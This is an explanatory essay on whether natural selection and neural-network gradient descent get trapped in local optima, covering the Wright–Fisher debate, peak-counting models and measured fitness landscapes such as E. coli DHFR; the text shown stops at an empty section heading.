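# Whether evolution and gradient descent get stuck in local optima

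## What it means for a search to be stuck

In 1932 the American geneticist Sewall Wright pictured evolution as movement over a hilly surface. Each point on the surface represents a combination of genes, and its height represents how well organisms with that combination reproduce. Natural selection moves a species uphill. Wright wrote that selection "will easily carry the species to the nearest peak", but that valleys separate this peak from "innumerable other peaks" that are higher (quoted in Krug and Oros, 2023, *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes*). He thought the central problem of evolution was what mechanism could let a species keep finding its way from lower peaks to higher ones.

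According to *Sewall Wright's Adaptive Landscape* (Skipper and Dietrich, 2012), Wright estimated that a species has about 10^1000 possible gene combinations, of which 10^800 are peaks. By that estimate, only one combination in 10^200 is a peak, but there are still far more peaks than any species could ever visit. Ronald Fisher, the British statistician and geneticist, had already objected in a 1931 letter that true peaks should be very rare, and biologists still argue over who was right.

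Much the same problem arises in gradient descent, the standard procedure for training the neural networks behind modern AI systems. A neural network is a mathematical function with a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training repeatedly makes small changes to these parameters to reduce the network's errors. Selection and gradient descent both improve a design in small steps, and neither can plan a detour through worse designs. Either could therefore stop at a design that no small change improves, even though much better designs exist.

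### Peaks, valleys and basins

A genotype is an organism's genetic sequence. A fitness landscape assigns a reproductive value, called fitness, to every possible genotype, and two genotypes are neighbours if a single mutation turns one into the other. An RNA molecule of 12 bases, with four possible bases at each position, has 4^12, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, but each sequence has only 36 neighbours. Krug and Oros concede that the landscape is a drastic simplification, since it leaves out the organism's development and its interactions with its environment. Wright used his diagram in two ways, with a point sometimes meaning one combination of genes and sometimes a whole population with a certain mix of gene frequencies. Skipper and Dietrich recount that his biographer, William Provine, thought the two could not be reconciled. In most of the landscapes that biologists now measure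 in the laboratory, each point is one genotype, and that is the meaning used from here on.

A loss landscape assigns a training error, the loss, to every setting of a network's parameters. Selection increases fitness and gradient descent reduces loss, so a fitness peak corresponds to a local minimum of the loss. Genotypes are discrete, and the smallest step between them is one mutation, whereas parameters vary continuously and one training step can change all of them slightly at once.

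A local optimum is a point, such as a peak of fitness or a minimum of loss, that no small change improves. The global optimum is the best point in the whole space. A fitness valley consists of the less fit genotypes between a population and a higher peak. A smooth surface can also have saddle points, where the slope is zero but some directions lead up and others down, as at the top of a mountain pass. The slope alone can't distinguish a saddle from an optimum. Fisher's objection to Wright rested on saddles, which he expected to far outnumber true peaks in a space with many dimensions.

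The basin of an optimum is the set of starting points from which a search can reach it. An accessible path is a route between two genotypes along which fitness rises at every step. Whether such a path exists depends on the landscape. Researchers measured two small landscapes in the mould *Aspergillus niger* by growing strains with different combinations of four mutations. *Evolutionary accessibility in tunably rugged fitness landscapes* (2012) counts the accessible paths in each landscape from the strain with all four mutations to the fittest strain, which has none of them. One landscape has six such paths, and the other has no such paths.

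### One step of gradient descent

Write θ for the full list of a network's parameters and L(θ) for the loss. The gradient, ∇L(θ), lists how steeply the loss rises as each parameter increases. One step of gradient descent is

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

where η, the learning rate, is a small positive number that sets the length of the step. The minus sign makes the step go downhill.

Suppose the loss is (θ − 3)², with a single parameter θ. At θ = 0 the loss is 9 and the slope is −6. With a step size of η = 0.1, one update moves θ to 0.6, where the loss is 5.76. Repeated steps bring θ closer to 3, where the slope is zero and the update leaves θ unchanged. For a small enough η, each step lowers the loss by roughly η times the squared length of the gradient, so the loss keeps falling as long as the slope isn't zero. In practice, engineers estimate the gradient from a small random sample of the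 training data, which makes each step somewhat noisy.

The loss (θ² − 1)² + 0.3θ + 0.4 has two minima, one near θ = 0.96, where the loss is 0.69, and a lower one near θ = −1.04, where it is 0.09. A ridge near θ = 0.08, where the loss is 1.41, separates them. With small steps, gradient descent from any starting point to the right of the ridge ends at the higher minimum. The update uses only the slope at the current point, which gives no information about whether a lower minimum exists elsewhere.

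### One step of natural selection

The simplest case for evolution is a population in which mutations are rare and selection is strong, a regime biologists call "strong selection, weak mutation". Almost all members then share one genotype at any given time, so the population occupies a single point on the landscape.

A step begins when one individual acquires a beneficial mutation. If the population's fitness is h and the mutant's is f, the mutant's relative advantage is s = (f − h)/h. Even with this advantage, a lone mutant can easily die without offspring. In a large population, its descendants eventually take over with probability of about 1 − e^(−2s), a formula that *Adaptive walks and distribution of beneficial fitness effects* (2013) takes from the geneticist Motoo Kimura. A mutation with a 5% advantage therefore has about a 9.5% chance of taking over, and most such mutations are lost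 by chance.

Suppose the population has 1,000 members and this mutation occurs in one birth in ten million. It then appears about once in 10,000 generations, and since most copies die out, the population needs about 105,000 generations on average to produce one that spreads through the whole population. The spread takes much less time. *A Driven Disordered Systems Approach to Biological Evolution in Changing Environments* (2021) gives it as ln(N²s)/s generations for a population of size N, which is about 216 here.

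After the takeover, every member carries the mutation and the process starts again from the new genotype. A series of such steps is an adaptive walk. The walk does not always follow the steepest route, because when several beneficial mutations are available, each one's chance of taking over is proportional to its probability of spreading. A mutation that raises fitness by 5% takes over instead of one that raises it by 1% about five times in six. *Length of adaptive walk on uncorrelated and correlated fitness landscapes* (2014) explains that the walk ends when the nearest fitter genotype is at least two mutations away.

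An adaptive walk strictly requires each beneficial mutation to take over the population long before the next one arrives, and large populations can easily violate this. *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor* applies the model to a stretch of eight DNA bases in *E. coli*, with more than 10^8 cells and 2.2 × 10^−10 mutations per base in each generation. At that size and mutation rate, a new mutant in the stretch appears about every six generations, whereas a mutation with a 5% advantage would need nearly 700 generations to take over. The assumption therefore holds only if a small minority of the mutants are beneficial. The adaptive walk is best treated as the case in which selection has the least help in moving a population off a peak.

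### Two genes and a valley

The smallest landscape with a trap needs only two genes. Let each come in two versions, a or A and b or B, with these fitnesses:

| Genotype | Fitness | Compared with ab |
|---|---|---|
| ab | 1.00 | |
| Ab | 0.98 | 2% worse |
| aB | 0.98 | 2% worse |
| AB | 1.05 | 5% better |

The genotype ab has two neighbours, Ab and aB, and both are less fit, so ab is a local optimum. An adaptive walk stops there even though AB, two mutations away, is fitter.

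A harmful mutation can spread by luck and open the way across a valley. Kimura's full formula for the probability that a mutation takes over a population, (1 − e^(−2s))/(1 − e^(−2Ns)), covers harmful mutations as well. For Ab, s is −0.02, and the probability is about 2 in 10^19 in a population of 1,000 but about 8% in a population of ten. So we can't judge how hard a valley is to cross from its depth alone. We also need to know the size of the population.

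Basins can overlap. With the same four numbers, Ab belongs to the basins of both optima, AB and ab. A population that starts at Ab can gain B and become AB, an advantage of 7.1%, or lose A and become ab, an advantage of 2.0%. If both mutations are equally common, the population ends at AB about 77% of the time and at ab the other 23%.

The valley is caused by epistasis, the dependence of one mutation's effect on which other mutations are present. Without epistasis, two mutations that each multiply fitness by 0.98 would together give 0.96. Here they give 1.05, because A is harmful next to b but beneficial next to B, and B is harmful next to a but beneficial next to A. Biologists call this pattern reciprocal sign epistasis, and it can come from ordinary chemistry. *Mechanistic causes of sign epistasis and its applications* describes a protein that works best at an intermediate level of activity.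 One mutation raises the activity too far and another lowers it too far, so each is harmful alone, but together they restore the intermediate level.

The reverse form appeared in yeast living on scarce glucose. *Reciprocal Sign Epistasis between Frequently Experimentally Evolved Adaptive Mutations* reports that mutations disabling the gene *MTH1* made the cells fitter, and so did extra copies of the sugar-transport genes *HXT6/7*. Cells with both changes were less fit than the original strain. Among these four strains, the two single mutants are therefore peaks, and the original strain and the double mutant form the valley between them.

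A landscape can have several peaks only if it contains reciprocal sign epistasis, but it can contain this pattern and still have a single peak, as *Relation Between the Number of Peaks and the Number of Reciprocal Sign* (Saona, Kondrashov and Khudiakova, 2022) points out. Adding a third gene shows why. Suppose the table above describes organisms with version c of that gene, and that version C allows the sequence abc (fitness 1.00), abC (1.01), AbC (1.02), ABC (1.04), ABc (1.05). Each step is a single mutation that raises fitness, so abc is no longer a local optimum, though it would look like one to someone who had measured only the first two genes.

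Even a real valley does not trap every population. *Evolutionary Accessibility of Mutational Pathways* notes that a sufficiently large population contains some double mutants at all times, and selection can then act on AB directly. How fast a population crosses the valley depends on the population's size, the mutation rate and the valley's depth.

### Three claims in one word

People who call a search stuck may mean that it has stopped at a local optimum, that this optimum is much worse than the best one, or that the search is still improving but too slowly to matter. These claims need different evidence, and evidence against one is not necessarily evidence against the others.

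Whether a search has stopped at a local optimum depends only on its immediate surroundings. For a genotype, one measures the fitness of every neighbour, which takes two measurements in the example above and 3,000 for a gene of 1,000 bases. For a network, one checks that the slope is zero and that the loss rises in every direction, because the slope is also zero at a saddle point. Even a thorough check does not show how good the other optima are.

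Showing that an optimum is poor requires something to compare it with, such as a map of the whole landscape or a physical limit on performance. It also requires deciding what counts as poor. AB is only 5% fitter than ab, but if the two compete at those rates, the ratio of AB to ab grows about 130-fold in 100 generations.

Simulations show that even when every walk ends on a peak, the quality of that peak can vary widely. In the *E. coli* landscape just mentioned, the eight bases are part of a site where the protein TetR binds and switches a gene off. *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor* reports that only 3% of the peaks gave strong switching, and that a minority of simulated populations reached one of them. In *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules* (Goldbach, Martin and Wagner, 2026), more than 80% of simulated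 populations found the highest peak of landscapes built from 12-base RNA molecules under the pairing rule that most natural RNA follows. The fitness values in the RNA study were random numbers attached to the molecules' folded shapes, so it provides little evidence about how good natural RNA is. But it does show that a walk that stops at a peak has not necessarily stopped at a bad one.

Slow progress is easy to mistake for either of these. An adaptive walk on a finite landscape has to reach a peak eventually, but this can take a very long time. It therefore doesn't follow that populations are already at a peak, as *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013) observes that biologists have assumed. At 105,000 generations per successful mutation, as in the earlier example, a climb of 100 steps with one beneficial mutation available at a time takes more than ten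 million generations, and for most of that time the population would look as if it had settled.

Training can also look stuck while the loss is still falling. Where the slope is 0.001 and the learning rate is 0.1, a step lowers the loss by about one ten-millionth, which is hard to tell from a true minimum on a chart of the training run. A low final loss shows that the network performs well on its training data, but not that it has reached a local optimum. Engineers often end a run because the computing budget is spent, when the slope is still above zero and there is no local optimum nearby.

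## How the number of dimensions affects the number of traps

In February 1931 Wright described to Fisher a space with one dimension for the frequency of each gene and another for fitness. He expected the surface to be "very humpy", because mutations that are harmful on their own can work well together. Fisher objected in a reply of 31 May that stable peaks should become rarer as the number of dimensions grows. *A Shifting Terrain* (Dietrich and Skipper, 2015) reports that Fisher thought a single peak with ridges along it more likely than a range of hills. On a surface with a single peak like this, mutation and selection are enough to take a population to the top without crossing a valley.

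Fisher's argument concerns stationary points, where the slope is zero. Along a one-dimensional curve, maxima and minima alternate, so half of the stationary points are maxima. In two dimensions, a peak has to be a maximum in both, and Fisher supposed that about a quarter of stationary points would be peaks. With n genes, he guessed that the fraction would be about 2^−n, and that each new mutation would have an even chance of destroying a peak's stability. At that rate, about one stationary point in a million is a peak for 20 genes, and about one in 10^301 for 1,000 genes.

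Wright conceded in reply that extra dimensions make a continuously upward path between two points more likely, but he still expected many peaks. He cited J. B. S. Haldane, the third founder of mathematical population genetics, who had argued that such a space could have more than one stable corner.

Coyne, Barton and Turelli (1997), in *A Critique of Sewall Wright's Shifting Balance Theory of Evolution*, side with Fisher on most questions but see a potential flaw in his argument here. The number of stationary points may grow so fast with the number of genes that the number of stable ones grows too, even if they are only a small fraction of the total.

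The one-parameter loss from the previous section has two minima with a ridge between them. Adding up 100 copies of it, each with its own parameter, gives a surface with 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, stationary points, because each parameter has three stationary values. About 10^30 of these points are minima and all but one of the rest are saddles, so saddles outnumber minima by about 4 × 10^17 to one. Gradient descent from a random start still ends at a minimum, with about half of the parameters in the higher of their two minima. The total loss there is about 39, whereas the lowest possible is about 9.

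Selection also comes to rest on a peak rather than at a random stationary point, however rare peaks are. The result of the search depends on how far it climbs before it reaches one.

### Why high stationary points are more often peaks

Fisher's guess treats the directions as independent coin tosses. Interactions between genes or parameters violate this assumption, because a surface can fall along every axis and still rise between them. The surface 3xy − x² − y² has zero slope at the origin and falls along both the x axis and the y axis, but it rises along the diagonal where x = y. A gradient method climbing this surface can leave along the diagonal once a little noise moves it off the origin, because each step changes both x and y. A search that could change only one of them at a time would stop at the origin.

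To test for a peak, mathematicians put the curvatures and cross-effects in a square table, the Hessian matrix, and compute its eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along the directions where the cross-effects vanish. A point is a peak if all the eigenvalues are negative. When the entries of the table are random numbers from a bell curve, the chance of this in two dimensions is about 15%, compared with Fisher's 25%. The chance is lower because the eigenvalues of a random matrix tend to be spaced apart, and spread-out numbers are less likely to all fall on one side of zero.

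David Dean and Satya Majumdar (2006) showed in *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices* that for large n the chance shrinks roughly as e^(−0.275n²). At n = 100 that is about 10^−1200, while 2^−100 is about 10^−30. If this applied to every stationary point, Fisher would have greatly underestimated how rare peaks are.

But it applies only where upward and downward curvature are equally likely, which is typical of points of average height. Alan Bray and David Dean (2007), in *Statistics of Critical Points of Gaussian Fields on Large-Dimensional Spaces*, counted the stationary points of smooth random landscapes by height and type. In these landscapes, height shifts all the curvatures together. A stationary point at average height curves upwards in about half of its directions, but this share falls steadily with height, and above a certain height nearly all stationary points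 are peaks. For a loss landscape, the pattern is reversed: stationary points with high loss are almost all saddles, and those with very low loss are mostly minima. Later work applied this idea to the training of neural networks.

In a smooth random landscape, a search is unlikely to find a trap while it is doing badly, but becomes more likely to find one as it improves. *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit* summarises rigorous results for a family of such landscapes, in which the average numbers of saddles grow exponentially with the dimension, and takes them to indicate many local maxima and many more saddles. If so, an evolving population would probably finish on a local peak rather than the global one.

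A protein shows some sign of the same pattern. *Experimental Rugged Fitness Landscape in Protein Sequence Space* fits a model to the infectivity of a virus that carries variants of one section of its coat protein. The fitted landscape has no local optima below middle height and a very large number above it. However, this pattern comes from the fitted model, and nobody counted the peaks directly.

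### Counting peaks among genotypes

Suppose that every genotype's fitness is assigned at random, independently of the others. This is called the House of Cards model, because a single mutation undoes all earlier adaptation. A genotype with k neighbours is a peak if it is fitter than all of them. The genotype and its neighbours are all equally likely to be the fittest, so the probability that it is a peak is 1/(k + 1).

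A stretch of nine DNA sites has 4^9, or 262,144, genotypes, each with 27 neighbours. One genotype in 28 is a peak, or about 9,360 in all. More sites lower the share of peaks but raise their number:

| DNA sites | Genotypes | Neighbours of each | Share that are peaks | Expected peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 262,144 | 27 | 3.6% | 9,362 |
| 20 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 60 | 1.6% | 1.8 × 10^10 |
| 100 | 1.6 × 10^60 | 300 | 0.33% | 5.3 × 10^57 |
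| 1,000 | 1.1 × 10^602 | 3,000 | 0.033% | 3.8 × 10^598 |

Each extra site multiplies the number of genotypes by four and only slightly lowers the share that are peaks, so the number of peaks almost quadruples.

In a landscape where every genotype's fitness is independent of the others, a genotype with 27 neighbours has a one in 28 chance of being a peak. If its comparisons with those neighbours were independent, like fair coin tosses, the chance would be one in 134 million. They are not independent because they all involve the same genotype. If it is fitter than the first ten neighbours it is compared with, it is probably very fit, and its chance of being fitter than the eleventh is 11/12.

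The expected number of peaks in Wright's example depends heavily on the model. His 10^1000 combinations come from 1,000 genes with ten versions each, so every combination has 9,000 neighbours. Under the House of Cards model, about 10^996 of the combinations would be peaks, far more than his estimate of 10^800. If each neighbour instead had an independent 50% chance of being less fit, the expected number would be about 10^−1709, or effectively none. That can't be right, because the fittest combination in a finite landscape is always a peak.

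The peaks of a random landscape also tend to be high, for much the same reason as in Bray and Dean's smooth landscapes. With 27 neighbours, a genotype of median fitness has that one-in-134-million chance of being a peak, while a genotype fitter than 99% of the others has a 76% chance. The average peak is fitter than about 97% of the landscape's 262,144 genotypes, which leaves about 9,000 that are fitter still.

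However, a genotype can be fitter than almost all others and still have mediocre fitness. Coyne and colleagues describe the NK model of Stuart Kauffman and Simon Levin, in which each of N genes contributes to fitness by an amount that depends at random on K other genes. As K rises, local optima become more numerous, and the optimum that selection is likely to reach gets closer to average fitness. Suppose that fitness is the mean of 1,000 such contributions, each a random number between 0 and 1, and that changing any gene redraws all of them. Almost every genotype then has a fitness very close to 0.5. A typical peak is fitter than 99.9% of genotypes but has a fitness of only about 0.53, while the best genotype has a fitness of about 0.81.

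### How likely an uphill route is

A landscape full of peaks might still have an uphill route from most places to the highest peak. Wright's concession to Fisher was about such routes, and we can calculate their number for the House of Cards model. Whether a route goes uphill depends only on the order of the fitness values, so we can replace each value with its rank, scaled from 0 for the least fit genotype to 1 for the fittest.

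Take two genotypes that differ at ℓ sites, with the second fitter by β on this scale. A direct path changes each of these sites once and makes no other changes. Krug and Oros derive the expected number of accessible ones in three steps:

1. The ℓ changes can happen in any order, which gives ℓ! paths. Each path passes through ℓ − 1 intermediate genotypes.
2. All the intermediates must lie between the two ends in fitness. Each does so with probability β, so all of them do with probability β^(ℓ−1).
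3. They must also come in rising order, and only one of their (ℓ − 1)! possible orders is right.

Multiplying the number of possible orders by the chance that any one of them rises throughout gives ℓ! × β^(ℓ−1) / (ℓ − 1)!, which simplifies to ℓβ^(ℓ−1). The huge number of orders almost cancels the tiny chance. For β = 0.9, the expected number of rising routes is 3.9 with ten sites but 0.003 with 100. Long direct routes exist only when β is very close to 1, above about 1 − (ln ℓ)/ℓ. For 100 sites this threshold is 0.954, so even if the destination is the fittest genotype, the starting point has to be among the least fit 5%.

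An average over all starting points would hide this. If the start is random and the destination is the fittest genotype, the expected number of direct accessible paths is exactly one, whatever the distance. At 100 sites, the average is one because about one start in 20 has roughly 20 or more paths and the rest have none.

Evolution can also take indirect paths. A site can change to a third base on the way to its final one, or a mutation can appear, help for a while, and later revert. Each detour makes a path longer and so less likely to rise at every step, but the number of possible paths grows much faster than this chance shrinks. As a result, there is a threshold in β that doesn't approach 1 as sequences get longer. A long rising path almost certainly doesn't exist if β is below the threshold, but when β is above it, the chance that at least one exists stays above some positive number for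 sequences of any length, and simulations suggest that this chance approaches 1.

The threshold depends on how many versions each site can take. For two long sequences that differ at every site, Krug and Oros give 0.881 with two versions per site and 0.509 with the four bases of DNA. If the destination is the fittest genotype, a random starting point should have an uphill route to it about 12% of the time with two versions and 49% of the time with four. With 20 freely interchangeable amino acids, the same equation puts the threshold near 0.16, which raises the chance of an uphill route to 84%. Real proteins have fewer routes because the genetic code allows only some amino acids to replace one another in a single DNA mutation. Near the threshold, a route between DNA sequences takes about 1.8 steps for every site at which they differ, so the detours are modest.

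These results support Fisher more strongly than the count of peaks does, since even a completely random landscape has uphill routes to its summit from about half of its DNA sequences. But selection favours uphill steps whether or not they lie on these routes. In a random landscape of 100 DNA sites, a walk that repeatedly moves to a random fitter neighbour reaches a peak after about six steps on average, while a route to the summit from the opposite side of the space takes about 180 steps. Nearly every walk therefore leaves the route early and ends on another peak.

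### When the directions depend on one another

In real organisms and networks, neighbouring points usually have similar fitness or loss, which can help or hinder a search. Coyne and colleagues suggest that a follower of Fisher could answer the counting problem by arguing that, because neighbouring genotypes have similar fitness, some apparent peaks may be parts of ridges.

A simple version of the NK model covers the cases between complete independence and complete randomness. It divides 100 genes, each with two versions, into separate groups of equal size. Each group contributes a random amount to fitness that depends on all the genes in the group and no others. A genotype is a peak only if every group is at its own peak.

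| Genes in each group | Expected peaks among the 10^30 genotypes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.8 million |
| 4 | 4.3 × 10^12 |
| 10 | 4.9 × 10^19 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^28 |

In the first row, no gene interacts with any other. The chance that a genotype is a peak is 2^−100, as in Fisher's formula, and because there are 2^100 genotypes, there is exactly one peak. Fisher's single peak results from genes acting separately. Once genes interact, even in pairs, the number of peaks grows exponentially with the number of genes.

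A landscape with fewer peaks can still be less likely to have an uphill path to the highest one. Krug and Oros show that when genes are divided into groups of any fixed size above one, the chance of an uphill path to the highest peak from the genotype opposite it falls exponentially as genes are added. With 50 pairs of genes, each pair needs its own uphill path, which exists with probability 2/3, so the chance for the whole genotype is (2/3)^50, or about one in 600 million. In a completely random landscape, which has far more peaks, the chance of an uphill path from a random start is about 12%.

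On average, only a third of the 50 pairs contain a trap, and a walk from a random start falls into at most about half of those, so it finishes with around 42 pairs at their best setting. The walk almost never reaches the best genotype, but it gets most of the available benefit. An overall slope also helps. If fitness on the random landscape tends to rise in one direction, even slightly, the chance of a direct uphill path from the low end to the high end approaches 100% as genes are added.

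A landscape where neighbouring genotypes have similar fitness can also have more peaks than a random one. Suppose each of 20 genes has a "tall" version that adds the same amount to an animal's height, and the best height needs ten tall versions. Any genotype with exactly ten is a peak, because any one mutation makes the animal too tall or too short. There are 184,756 such genotypes, or 18% of the total. In a random landscape of the same size, only 5% would be peaks.

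Wright analysed this kind of selection in 1935. According to Coyne and colleagues, he usually thought of peaks as different genotypes that produce the same best phenotype but differ in their side effects. A population stuck on one of these peaks would lose little fitness by it. The peaks are also easy to reach. Starting from the genotype with no tall versions, a population can gain ten tall versions in any of 3.6 million orders, and every step increases fitness. Krug and Oros also find many peaks and many uphill routes to them in a broader class of landscapes, which includes models of how bacteria evolve antibiotic resistance.

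A memory chip is harder to reconcile with Fisher's argument. A chip that stores a mebibyte has more than eight million cells connected in a regular grid. Changing any single connection makes the chip worse, so its design is a local optimum in a space with millions of dimensions, which should be almost impossible according to the coin-toss calculation. A better layout may exist, such as one with an extra row of cells and one column fewer, but reaching it would require changing many connections at once.

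The chip is in this position because its parts were designed to fit one another. The parts of evolved genomes and trained networks have also been fitted together over a long process, so the assumption that directions are independent is weakest late in a search, where it matters most. Many of the nominal dimensions may not be separate directions. If 10,000 parameters fall into 20 clusters that are useful only when all their members change together, the chance of a trap is closer to 2^−20, about one in a million, than to 2^−10,000.

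Defenders of the argument reply that a large enough network has room for two methods. Its output could be a weighted mix of the old method and a better one, and training could shift the weight to the better one without raising the loss. This works if the network already contains the better method. But while that method's weight is zero, its parameters don't affect the loss, so training doesn't improve them. The reply therefore depends on something else to build the method, such as a lucky initialization or an incomplete version that already lowers the loss.

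### The cost of having many directions

Having many dimensions can slow a search even where it removes traps. If a slope in 1,000 dimensions has no local optima but only one parameter affects the result, a search that changes one parameter at a time spends 99.9% of its trials on changes that do nothing.

Half of all small random steps across all 1,000 dimensions lead to some improvement, but the improvement is small. A random direction is almost at right angles to the steepest one, so a step along it typically gains about 1/√n as much as a step of the same length straight up the slope, where n is the number of dimensions. That is about 3% for 1,000 dimensions and 0.1% for a million. Gradient descent can follow the steepest direction because a single calculation gives the slope for every parameter.

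Selection involves no such calculation and can act only on mutations that have already arisen. If all mutations are equally common and one of the 3,000 neighbours of a 1,000-base gene is fitter, the gene is not at a peak, but 2,999 out of every 3,000 mutants are no improvement. A gene ten times as long, again with one fitter neighbour, would produce 29,999 useless or harmful mutants for each good one. Because the longer gene also mutates ten times as often, the good mutation would arise just as often, but ten times as many offspring would carry one of the others.

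## How often selection reaches high peaks in measured fitness landscapes

In the simple models of the previous section, 100 genes can produce anywhere from one peak to 10^28, depending on how the genes interact. Biologists can find out which pattern real genes follow by measuring fitness landscapes, but only for short stretches of DNA. A laboratory can build and test nearly all 262,144 variants of a nine-base stretch, but a whole gene has far too many to test.

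### How biologists measure a landscape

Early measured landscapes were very small. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, describe a 2006 experiment on five mutations in an *E. coli* gene for β-lactamase, an enzyme that breaks down penicillin. The mutations can occur in 120 orders, and fitness rises at every step in only 18 of them. Interactions between the mutations therefore rule out most routes, but a landscape of 32 genotypes has little room for local peaks where a population could get stuck.

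Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023), in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, mapped a landscape about 8,000 times larger. They studied the *E. coli* gene for dihydrofolate reductase (DHFR), an essential enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. Using the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9, they made every combination of bases at nine positions in the gene, which encode three neighbouring amino acids. They then grew all the variants together in a weak dose of trimethoprim and sequenced DNA from before and after. A variant whose share of the population rose was fitter than one whose share fell. This gave fitness values for 261,382 variants, or 99.7% of the total. The team also grew 30 variants separately, and their growth rates matched the fitness estimates almost perfectly.

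About 93% of the variants had such low fitness that their enzyme was probably inactive. The team discarded every inactive variant that was more than one mutation away from a working one, and kept the largest connected group among the rest. This group contains 135,178 genotypes, of which 18,019 have a working enzyme.

Researchers then use the measured fitness values to simulate adaptive walks on a computer. Each walk starts from a random genotype and moves at each step to a randomly chosen fitter neighbour. Because these studies don't observe evolution itself, they estimate how often selection would reach a given set of peaks from the share of simulated walks that end there.

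### Most walks on the DHFR landscape end on high peaks

Papkou and colleagues found 514 peaks among the 135,178 genotypes, and 408 of these peaks are less fit than the natural gene. They classed 74 of the 514 as high. All the high peaks have one of two similar amino acids at the same position in the enzyme. For all but one of them, cells with that genotype grow more than 2.7 times as fast as cells with the natural gene when the drug is present. Only 14% of the peaks are high, but 76.5% of the simulated walks ended on one.

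The high peaks have far larger basins than the low peaks, with a median of 93,597 genotypes, or 69% of the landscape, compared with 28. The basins of the high peaks overlap so much that the team treats them as a single basin of 104,496 genotypes, or 77% of the landscape. Since 76.5% of all walks end on a high peak, nearly every walk that starts in this shared basin must end on one.

Fitness rises at every step along only a small share of the long routes to a high peak, but there are so many routes that this hardly matters. Among the shortest routes from a genotype two mutations away from the peak, 86% rise at every step, compared with 21% at five mutations and 1% at nine. Nine mutations can occur in 362,880 orders, so even 1% leaves up to about 3,600 routes that rise at every step.

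In *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, Li and Zhang (2025) repeated the simulation with a million walks and got 76.4%. They then restored the genotypes the original team had discarded. The complete landscape has 4,055 peaks, and 69.1% of walks ended on the highest 14% of them.

The two percentages are only loosely comparable, because the 69.1% figure counts many walks as successes that the original study would have counted as failures. The highest 14% of 4,055 peaks is 567 peaks, more than the smaller landscape has in total. Only about 106 peaks are fitter than the natural gene, so more than 450 of the 567 are less fit than it. Nearly all of the larger landscape's 3,541 extra peaks are inactive variants surrounded by other inactive variants, and the fitness differences among these variants are probably mostly measurement noise.

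### Why the landscape is less rugged than it first appeared

The success of the walks seemed remarkable partly because Papkou and colleagues thought their landscape had about as many peaks as a completely random one. In a random landscape, a genotype with 27 neighbours has a one in 28 chance of being a peak. They multiplied this chance by the number of working genotypes, which gives about 644 expected peaks, not far from the 514 they found.

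Li and Zhang showed that this calculation is wrong. The one in 28 chance of being a peak applies to a genotype drawn at random from the whole landscape, but a working genotype is already fitter than all its inactive neighbours. On average, it has about nine inactive neighbours and 18 working ones. It has to beat only the 18, so its chance of being a peak is closer to one in 19, and genotypes with fewer working neighbours are even more likely to be peaks. Li and Zhang got 1,487 peaks on average when they shuffled fitness values among the working genotypes only, and 5,913 when they shuffled all the values. The real landscape has about a third as many peaks as the first kind of shuffled landscape and about a twelfth as many as the second.

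The study also used the Rough Mount Fuji model to estimate what success rate to expect from a landscape with this many peaks. In this model, a genotype loses one point of fitness for every site where it differs from a chosen best genotype, and gains or loses a random amount. Larger values of σ, the size of the random part, make the landscape more rugged. With nine DNA sites, 96.3% of walks reached one of the highest 14% of peaks at σ = 0.5, but only 26.4% did at σ = 10.

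Real landscapes generally did no better than model landscapes of the same size and share of peaks, and some did worse. A modest overall slope with some randomness is therefore enough to explain the DHFR result, so the result is not evidence that biology has a special property that makes its landscapes easy to climb.

### How much success varies between landscapes

Li and Zhang ran the same test on five other landscapes from earlier experiments. The last column of the table compares the number of peaks with the average number after shuffling all the fitness values.

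| Landscape | Sites that vary | Genotypes measured | Peaks | Peaks relative to shuffled landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* DHFR, complete | 9 bases | 261,382 | 4,055 | 43% |
| Yeast transfer RNA | 10 bases | 4,176 | 85 | 27% |
| *E. coli* site where protein synthesis starts | 9 bases | 197,890 | 2,388 | 27% |
| Sea anemone fluorescent protein | 13 amino acids | 8,192 | 75 | 13% |
| GB1, an antibody-binding protein from *Streptococcus* | 4 amino acids | 149,362 | 182 | 9% |
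| Omicron spike protein | 15 sites | 32,739 | 135 | 7% |

The Omicron landscape measures how tightly the coronavirus's spike protein binds to ACE2, the receptor on human cells, and each site has two versions. In the GB1 landscape, each of the four positions can hold any of the 20 amino acids.

Across these six landscapes, between 32.4% and 96.9% of walks reached the highest 14% of peaks. The share was relatively high for GB1 and Omicron, which have few peaks for their size, and lowest for the fluorescent protein. On completely random landscapes it was about 25%, whether they had five sites or ten. The 14% cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, but the pattern was similar when Li and Zhang used cutoffs of 1%, 5% or 25%.

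Even random landscapes exceed 14%, because a higher peak tends to have a larger basin. A peak's neighbours are all less fit than it is, but the neighbours of a very high peak can still be quite fit. More genotypes are then less fit than those neighbours and have an uphill route through them to the peak. Li and Zhang found that peak height and basin size were strongly correlated in all six measured landscapes, with coefficients from 0.69 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

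Papkou and colleagues attributed their result to this correlation between peak height and basin size. But the correlation measures only how consistently basins grow with height, not how much larger the high peaks' basins are. Suppose a landscape has 100 peaks, 14 of them high. About 25% of walks end on a high peak if each high peak attracts twice as many walks as each low one, and about 77% do if each attracts 20 times as many. The correlation could be close to perfect in both cases. The fluorescent protein landscape has the strongest correlation of the six, 0.97, and the lowest success rate.

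Basin size also imperfectly predicts where walks end, because a peak's basin includes every genotype with an uphill route to it, even if walks from that genotype almost never take that route. As a landscape becomes more rugged, a genotype has routes to more low peaks, and a walk may turn towards one of them at each fork.

In the Rough Mount Fuji landscapes, Li and Zhang estimated that ruggedness affected success about 63 times as much as the height–basin correlation did. This figure should be treated with some caution because both quantities depend on σ in this model, which makes their effects hard to separate. In the measured landscapes, success doesn't consistently fall as ruggedness rises. When each landscape's peak count is divided by that of its shuffled version, the complete DHFR landscape scores more than three times as high as the fluorescent protein's, yet its walks succeed about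 twice as often. Ruggedness explains much of the variation in the model, but it doesn't reliably predict the result for a given gene.

### Binding sites where most walks fail

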